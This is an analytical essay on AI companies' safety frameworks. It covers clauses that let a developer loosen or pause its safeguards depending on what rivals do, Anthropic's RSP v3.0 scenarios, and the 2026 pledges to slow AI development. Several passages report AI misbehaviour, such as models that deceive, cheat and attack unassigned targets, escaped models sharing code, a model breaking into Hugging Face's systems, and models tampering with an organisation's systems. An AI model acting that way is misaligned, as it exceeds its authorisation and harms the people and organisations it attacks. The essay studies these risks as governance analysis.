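| Google DeepMind | Security may be adjusted if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | How well the company protects its model from theft |
| Meta | A model is critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model | Whether the model counts as critical |
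| Microsoft | Assessors consider what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download | How dangerous the company judges its model to be |
| Amazon | Thresholds concern help beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search | Possibly whether the model crosses a threshold |

In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed its broader provision, which had let adoption of its protocols depend on what others did. The company continued to argue that some measures have little social value unless the whole industry takes them.

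Because OpenAI's baseline for biological help is fixed at 2021, a rival's release cannot stop a model from counting as High and can only affect the safeguards that OpenAI then requires. Under Meta's test, a rival's release can affect whether the model counts as critical at all. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, either of which would be enough for a terrorist to build a weapon. Taken literally, Meta's test would classify neither as critical, because the terrorist could use the other one instead. A company using this test would therefore have no safeguard to lower and no adjustment to announce. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

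In the passages that Williams and colleagues quote, none of these four companies promises to announce an adjustment or to stay ahead of the rival it is compared with. OpenAI's clause is stricter as written. The European Union's code of practice does not settle whether companies may make such comparisons. It appears to let them consider openly available models when deciding how well to protect a model from theft, but it is less clear about other safety measures.

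### Testing the argument from marginal risk

According to the marginal-risk argument, a costly safeguard achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A developer that keeps the safeguard may also lose business to a less careful rival. Williams and colleagues note that no framework openly states this commercial worry, and that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

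Other industries compare new risks with existing ones, but they rarely let a competitor's failings lower the standard. European transport rules, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Virus research is a closer parallel, since one more laboratory may add little risk if many already work with the same virus, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

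The argument is most convincing for misuse, but even there it holds only if attackers know that the rival's unprotected model exists and can help them, and can easily switch to it. An attacker who already uses a famous model might never find a more dangerous but obscure one, in which case weaker safeguards on the famous model would create a new opportunity. The argument also requires that attackers gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider this condition unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone.

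The argument mostly fails for accidents, because each company's model endangers that company's own users. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each, and bad medical advice from a model seriously harms one user in a million each year with safeguards and five in a million without them. If both keep their safeguards, the advice harms 200 people a year. If one drops them, the number rises to 600, and if the other follows, it rises to 1,000. The second company's decision harms 400 more people, as many as the first company's did.

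OpenAI's clause concerns only severe harm, so it doesn't cover harm of this sort. It does cover cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own initiative, and these add up across companies in much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped models might exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour. OpenAI's framework separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own. The loosening clause doesn't make this distinction. If OpenAI limited the clause to safeguards against malicious users, the argument for it would support it much better.

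### Judging a rival's safeguards

Even where the argument holds, a company first needs to know whether the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. Developers struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A company has less information about a rival's model, and the rival's published results may come from tests that are not comparable or may exaggerate what the model can do.

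Safeguards are even harder to assess. A rival may keep some of them secret because publishing them would help attackers or competitors. Testing the model from outside may not reveal them all, particularly those the rival applied before release. Different methods can also work equally well, so a model that lacks a familiar safeguard is not necessarily less safe. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work.

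Many of these difficulties could produce errors in the same direction. A company might overrate the danger of a rival's model or underrate the rival's safeguards. Either mistake would make it easier for the company to justify lowering its own safeguards, and commercial pressure encourages both. Companies have occasionally tested each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, which should reduce such errors.

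### How matching could lower safeguards

Small errors can accumulate when companies respond to each other. Suppose two developers' safeguards both start at 100 on a scale of effectiveness. The developers take turns matching each other, and each underrates the other's safeguards by 10 percent because some are hidden. The first developer sees the other's 100 as 90 and lowers its own safeguards to 90. The second sees that 90 as 81 and lowers its own to 81. After six moves, the level is 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 53, though each developer believes it has only matched the other.

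If each developer instead stays 5 percent above the level it sees, every move multiplies the level by 0.9 × 1.05, or 0.945. The level falls more slowly but still drops to 71.

| Move | Level with exact matching | Level when each stays 5% above what it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 95 |
| 2 | 81 | 89 |
| 3 | 73 | 84 |
| 4 | 66 | 80 |
| 5 | 59 | 75 |
| 6 | 53 | 71 |

If only one of the two keeps the 5 percent margin, the level falls to 62. If each developer underrates the other by a fraction e, preventing the slide altogether requires a margin of at least e ÷ (1 − e), which is about 11 percent for an error of 10 percent and 25 percent for an error of 20 percent. A developer that knew the size of its error could correct it directly.

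Safeguards can fall even if the errors are unbiased. Suppose the first developer is equally likely to see the other's 100 as 90 or as 110. A loosening clause lets it drop to 90 in the first case but does not require it to rise to 110 in the second, so its first move lowers the level by 5 points on average. A company that also promised to match better safeguards, as Anthropic has, would sometimes move back up.

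Real safeguards do not fit on a single scale, and a company that is allowed to lower them may choose not to. No known case resembles this slide, but OpenAI's four conditions would have to prevent it if several companies began to use such clauses.

Rigorous confirmation would prevent the first move if it were accurate, because it would show that the rival's safeguards were just as good. It would not help if OpenAI carefully checked all its evidence and still missed the hidden safeguards. The condition would be stronger if OpenAI had to show its findings to the rival, or to an outside evaluator with access to both companies, before acting.

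If each company had to stay more protective than the other and judged the other accurately, that requirement would be enough by itself, since neither could go below the other. If each underrates the other by 10 percent, a 5 percent margin only slows the decline in protection. The information that OpenAI must share could matter more than the margin. Suppose the rival sees OpenAI's level correctly, but OpenAI still underrates the rival by 10 percent, and both keep a 5 percent margin. After six moves, starting with OpenAI's, OpenAI is at about 93 and the rival at about 98, so correcting the errors on one side almost stops the decline.

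Public acknowledgement would give the rival a chance to object that OpenAI had misjudged it. It would also make the clause legally riskier to use. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognises a risk, introduces a safeguard and later weakens it may find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. This risk could discourage routine use, much as a penalty does for the escape clauses in trade agreements. However, other developers would also learn from an announcement that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards, and some might treat that as a reason to lower theirs.

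The remaining condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, could stop the slide even if the misjudgments continued, but only if it applied to the total change since the start. If OpenAI compared each move only with the one before, it could approve a series of small reductions, and the level could still reach 53. Suppose instead that OpenAI moved first and treated any level below 85 as a meaningful increase in risk. With exact matching, it would go down to 90 but refuse to go to 73 next. With the 5 percent margin, it would go down to 95 but refuse to go to 84 next. In either case, it would then hold its level however far the rival fell.

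## Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors

OpenAI needs a special clause to lower its safeguards because its framework otherwise requires them whatever rivals do. Anthropic's policy worked much the same way until February 2026. Anthropic now promises its strictest safety standard only in certain competitive situations, so it has less need for such a clause.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

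In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until the company had protections that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and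 press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic sometimes found its own rules awkward to follow. In October 2024, it reported finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The threshold for automated research was a more serious problem. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold as it then stood, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. A developer in this position has a motive to find that its model falls short of the threshold, because crossing it could be very expensive.

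Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause. For each dangerous capability, the policy now sets out what Anthropic plans to do alone and what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy says of these recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for AI that automates research. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, and systematically examine its models for bad behaviour. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, even with the backing of a leading state, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and models that have acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic expects this to require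 roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but its own plan does not promise that level.

Appendix A of the policy links the two lists. It describes three situations in which Anthropic must take account of its competitors. In two of them, Anthropic must delay its own work if necessary.

### The meaning of "highly capable"

Both commitments that can force a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that cross its threshold for automated research, either because they could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or because the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly through automation.

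The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. The new pace must be twice what the company would have expected without much help from AI. It must also be twice the fastest pace the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other sources of progress were declining, so that the overall pace stayed the same.

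This definition is hard to apply to other companies because one test refers to Anthropic's researchers and the other depends on Anthropic's estimate of how fast progress would be without AI. To apply the tests to OpenAI, Anthropic would need to know how much of OpenAI's research OpenAI's models could do and how quickly its unreleased models were improving.

### The three scenarios

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence needed | Response | Delay |
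|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | As needed, while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument | Strong evidence | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | As needed, until Anthropic has done so |
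| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

In the scenario where Anthropic leads its competitors, it promises to use that lead for safety. This duty begins only once Anthropic has clear evidence about competitors, but it ends as soon as the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Doubt about a rival's progress can therefore prevent a delay or end one early.

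The restart condition also doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs ten months of work to show that its model is safe. The clause could delay Anthropic for at most four months, after which it could proceed with six months of that work undone. The rival has no reason to slow down in the meantime, since the delay gives it time to catch up. A leader might still accept these terms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while when the risk is high, even if its rival never does.

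The second scenario is closer to a reciprocal pledge, because it gives a careful developer some assurance that Anthropic will not undercut it on safety. But if even one careless developer has a highly capable model, Anthropic no longer has to match all the careful ones.

Anthropic may lack strong evidence that its rivals are careful even when all of them are. If there were four such rivals, and Anthropic had an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41 percent chance of getting it about all four (0.8⁴). Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It hopes that other developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety, as it intends to do. The policy doesn't list the competitors that count, so it is unclear how much the commitments would depend on companies in China.

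A single competitor can trigger general upleveling, which applies to models at any level of capability. Because it only raises safeguards, it works against the gradual weakening of them that loosening clauses could cause. It is also the weakest of the three commitments, because Anthropic promises only to make an effort, and only for measures that would be no more burdensome for it than for the competitor.

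### Close rivals with weak safeguards

Suppose Anthropic and one rival are both about to build highly capable models, and the rival cannot show that its model is safe. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and neither does the second, because the rival's safety is weak. The third might apply if the rival were better at one safeguard, but it would not require a delay. Anthropic could then go ahead without a strong argument that catastrophic risk from its own model was contained.

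| Competitors' progress | Competitors' safety | Must Anthropic delay if it cannot show that its model is safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly well behind | Strong or weak | Yes, until the lead is gone |
| Close | Strong at every close competitor | Yes, until it matches them |
| Close | Weak at one or more | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell | Strong or weak | No, unless strong evidence shows that every close competitor is safe |

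Anthropic left this gap on purpose, because it thinks that stopping alone would do harm in a race against careless rivals. But Appendix A, like OpenAI's loosening clause, treats misuse and loss of control alike, although a rival's carelessness is a much weaker excuse for risking loss of control. Anthropic could narrow the gap by promising to delay if it risks losing control of its own models, even when its rivals are careless.

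In situations that Appendix A does not cover, Anthropic would still have to follow its own plans, and it says that it "would strongly consider pausing". Since April 2026 the policy has also stated more clearly that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Neither statement gives rivals or the public much assurance that it would pause.

Anthropic also has extra reporting duties if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its share of that risk is small. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

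### Applying the clauses in late 2026

In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among AI models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. This ranking does not settle whether Anthropic is "in the lead" in Appendix A's sense, which depends on who is about to have a highly capable model.

Anthropic has probably met its half of the condition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording of the company's filings for its stock market listing. On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated research. On November 10, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

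The day before the second filing, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and safety. In it, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 itself had not met the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, because the threshold can be met by acceleration that the company only expects. But the filing does not identify the future models or give a date for them. If they are coming soon, Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, as the lead scenario requires.

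Earlier estimates show how close the judgment was. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. With the ninefold yearly baseline that Anthropic uses as an example, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year, and a factor of two means 81-fold. Few people would expect the danger to differ much between those figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

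The condition about competitors is much harder to meet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on November 30 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage at more length, including Amodei's estimate that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic does not define "soon", but a rival a few months behind would qualify on most readings.

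Public rankings don't provide clear evidence of a lead either, because they leave out unreleased models. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5 and was using the stronger one heavily in its own work. To establish a lead, Anthropic would need clear evidence that OpenAI had nothing comparable on the way. The lead scenario therefore almost certainly does not hold.

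The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures probably doesn't hold either. Anthropic would need strong evidence that every close competitor could contain catastrophic risk, and one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems only months earlier. Anthropic is not known to have found that either scenario applies. In late 2026 it seems to be in neither, or at least unable to show that it is in one.

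Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei, its CEO, said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

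For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half of its lead. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage for safety when nothing obliges it to, but only weak evidence that Appendix A works, because Amodei presented the delay as a proactive decision rather than a response to competitors' actions. Nobody outside the company could have predicted it from the three scenarios.

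### Who decides

Anthropic decides whether each scenario applies. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk report and on the plans that follow from it. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

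Anthropic must obtain outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic gives the reviewer an almost complete version and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

These checks apply to the risk report, but Anthropic doesn't have to state there whether any of the three scenarios applies. It must discuss whether it has crossed its capability thresholds, but must compare itself with competitors only if it relies partly on marginal risk. So far it has had little need to rely on marginal risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in its models is low and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic did raise one rating,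 for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low" after several cyber incidents.

OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause that lets it loosen its safeguards, so outsiders would learn when it lowered one. Anthropic's main clauses require a delay, so outsiders would most need to know when the company had considered a clause and decided that it did not apply, but Anthropic could decide this without telling anyone.

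Zinner found Anthropic's November determination in the company's filing to investors but found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. A few days earlier, METR had noted that Anthropic had redacted its forecasts for future models. The public therefore knows that the company expects its research to accelerate dramatically, but cannot check the forecasts behind that expectation.

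### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly with the collective-action argument that a careful developer that stops alone lets careless ones set the pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds a more hopeful reason for staying near the front, arguing that good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

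Recruitment may well spread practices that appeal to engineers, but it seems less likely to spread a long pause, which would hurt a company far more. The argument also gives Anthropic a reason to protect its lead, whereas the lead scenario would require Anthropic to use it up.

Holden Karnofsky, who proposed an escape clause of this kind in 2024 and now works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He expected some people to be upset, and acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself in advance.

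Critics, including many on the AI discussion forum LessWrong, dispute that impression. They say Anthropic presented its promise as unconditional while it was winning trust and recruiting staff, then made it conditional when keeping it looked likely to hurt the company. Mowshowitz similarly concluded from the listing documents in October 2026 that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own and that its business plan relied on recursive self-improvement. The six-week delay that Amodei disclosed a month later counts against the first conclusion, although the delay was short.

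The earlier text gives each side some support. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had reserved an exception to its promise, but the exception applied only if another developer had reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not claim in February 2026 that this had happened. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore replaced the promise without using the exception. Making the change openly and early was more honest than waiting for a crisis, but it ended the old promise before anyone could see whether Anthropic would keep it under pressure.

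The same could happen to Appendix A. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, though most of the later changes were small. It still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2. A notice period longer than the usual gap between competitors, perhaps six months, would make the commitments more believable, because Anthropic could not revise them just as a delay began to hurt it.

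*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the risk reports and published safety goals as gains in transparency, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. On balance, GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it would not keep. It worries most that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable reports and goals. When OpenAI announced in August that it would change its framework, it cited its own models' cyber abilities as the reason and did not mention Anthropic's example.

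## The 2026 pledges to slow down if others do

For much of 2026, before Anthropic delayed its next model, the heads of several frontier developers said they would favour a slower pace if their rivals slowed too. Such statements can express an expectation, an intention or a commitment. An expectation is a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone breaking a promise, and an intention is a plan that the company may change. Only a commitment gives others grounds for complaint if the company does something else.

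### Hopes and requests from January to July

At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every company and country would join. Hassabis said he thought so. His answer was an opinion about a hypothetical case and did not commit Google DeepMind to anything. The condition was also very demanding, since it would not be met if even one country refused.

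In June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research group on AI's effects on society, wrote that if other developers verifiably slowed down, "we expect that we would" too. This condition is easier to meet than Hassabis's, though rivals would have to do more than announce a slowdown. But the institute stated only an expectation. An OpenAI memo that month called for coordinated slowing. A company can make that call and still work at full speed until the others agree.

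The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace this work.

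The signatories made no promise to slow down, even conditionally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, so that each would know the others were worried too. That could matter in an assurance game, where a company holds back only if it expects its rivals to do the same. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

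The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, later put the number of signatories at more than 1,300. IFP divides their case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automation would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good response. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation. The last claim is modest enough that people who oppose slowing down now could still accept it, because nobody has to use the option.

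### Amodei's September essay

In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the breach of Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of AI agents could attack targets nobody had assigned to it.

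Amodei still thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thought that gaining "even an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Companies would keep training models during a slowdown, but they would take the time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

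The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, regardless of what its rivals did. Evaluators could check whether a company had slowed down, but their presence would not make it do so. The slowdown comes in the second step, which Amodei proposed without promising what Anthropic would do if particular rivals agreed. Some forms of coordination would also need government support because they might break competition law.

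The replies came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, wrote that "Dario is right". He had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Sam Altman agreed about pacing and went further on the outside evaluators, saying "we will do the same" (quoted in *Pacing the frontier*, Reece, 2026).

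Altman's reply is some evidence that one company's commitment can prompt another, since it came two and a half hours after the essay. But it matched the promise of access, not a promise to slow down. None of the three replies gave a speed, a date or a condition, and Berkowitz noted that the companies had not yet shown that they agreed on what "slow" meant. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a stock market listing is a bigger sacrifice than posting a supportive message, but it does not limit how fast OpenAI develops its models.

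### How far a lead over China allows democracies to slow

In the second step, Amodei said, companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create what he called a "significant national security risk".

Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and Chinese developers keep a steady pace. The Americans could stop completely for nine months, or work at half speed for 18 months, before losing the lead. Both choices delay American progress by nine months in total, so a gentler slowdown lasts longer but does not gain any more time.

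Amodei hoped the plan would gain a year or two, but in November he estimated that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, democracies acting alone could gain at most a year, and would use up their whole lead doing so. They could gain more if export controls on chips slowed China down, or if Chinese developers relied on copying American advances and so slowed down too. Otherwise, gaining the time Amodei wanted would require an agreement with China.

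Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Someone would still have to judge when the talks had failed.

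The limit also depends on how people measure a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities count, how large the advantage must be and how long it must last. A country might have the best model and still be behind in manufacturing, energy or engineering talent. If the United States led by nine months in writing software and by three in robotics, the limit would allow nine months of slowdown or three, depending on which capability mattered more.

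The limit therefore works much like a loosening clause. News of a Chinese advance would be a reason to speed up even if American models had not become safer. American companies would have the same motive to exaggerate China's progress as to underrate a rival's safeguards.

### The wait and the delay announced in November

Amodei published the second essay on November 30. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

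Anthropic's new commitment was a waiting period, which Amodei described as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). During those days, the company can still use the new model for safety research and its older models for any research.

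Whether a model advances the frontier depends on what rivals have. Suppose each model has a single capability score and the best one so far, a rival's, scores 100. If Anthropic trains a model that scores 102, it has to wait before using it. If the rival reaches 103 a day earlier, the same Anthropic model no longer advances the frontier, and Anthropic may use it immediately. A rival's release can therefore cancel the wait, so the commitment restrains Anthropic only when it leads.

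That would be a sensible way to avoid extending a lead, but it leaves the trigger unclear. If the frontier includes rivals' unreleased models, Anthropic often cannot tell where it is. If it includes only released models, Anthropic might have to wait even when a rival has a better unreleased model. A new model may also be better than its rivals at some tasks and worse at others.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Pretraining will begin in January only if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

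The six-week training delay may be a large sacrifice for Anthropic without gaining the public much time. Lifland estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime, though he suspects this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait should achieve more if Anthropic keeps it up throughout a period of rapid progress. In Lifland's model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

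Häggström finds the 14-day wait inadequate almost beyond words. If AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, and if all progress stops during each wait, the policy gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström intends both assumptions to be generous, and the second certainly is, since researchers and older models will keep working during each wait.

Amodei answers that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Lifland also sees value in practising the method before more depends on it. These are good reasons to start with 14 days, but not to keep the wait that short. Anthropic has set no date or condition for lengthening it.

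### The law that Amodei proposes

The second essay also outlines a US law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

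The law would also impose a waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could increase substantially. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. That would fit within a six-month lead over China, but with little to spare.

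Amodei prefers to control the overall pace of AI by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, arguing that the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes over which models are safe enough. A regulator can measure computing power more easily than judge a safety argument, although a cap would also restrict harmless research.

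Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also agrees with the proposal that states should be able to pass stricter laws of their own, and that obeying the federal law should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness.

Amodei wants everyone to wait at least 60 days, while Anthropic will wait 14 on its own. The 46-day difference roughly measures how much restraint depends on what rivals do. Anthropic could pledge to wait 60 days as soon as named rivals promised the same, which wouldn't require Congress to act.

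### What a complete pledge needs

Other companies can rely on a reciprocal pledge only if it names the parties whose restraint counts and states what they must do to trigger it. The pledge must also name an arbiter, set a duration and say when work can restart. The table applies these criteria to the 2026 statements, including those never meant as pledges.

| Statement | Named parties | Trigger | Arbiter | Duration | Restart condition |
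|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January | Missing ("every" company and country) | All of them pause | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Anthropic Institute, June | Missing ("others") | Others verifiably slow down | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Employees' statement, July | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Amodei's plan for democracies, September | Missing (frontier companies in general) | An agreement on common limits | Partly missing (evaluators would check compliance) | No longer than the lead over China | Missing, apart from the loss of the lead |
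| Anthropic's wait, November | Anthropic | Its new model advances the frontier | Missing, so Anthropic decides | 14 days | The 14 days end |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | Anthropic | Missing (it had already begun) | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

The statements that depend on rivals' restraint are expectations or proposals, and they leave out most of the details. Anthropic's two measures from November are much more precise, but neither requires anything of rivals. A rival therefore couldn't tell from the statements in the table what it would gain from Anthropic by slowing down.

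A complete pledge can be short. For example, Anthropic could promise that if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX all signed by March 1, it would apply a 60-day wait to every new model from April 1 for one year. A single evaluator with access to all four companies would decide whether they were complying. If it found a breach, the other companies could drop the wait until the company at fault had made up the days it missed. The fixed start date would prevent each company from waiting for another to stop first. The four companies would still have to make sure their agreement was legal.

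### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, had already set out a fuller scheme. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain kinds of research and development, and other developers are notified and pause related work. During the pause, researchers analyse the danger and put precautions in place. The companies resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

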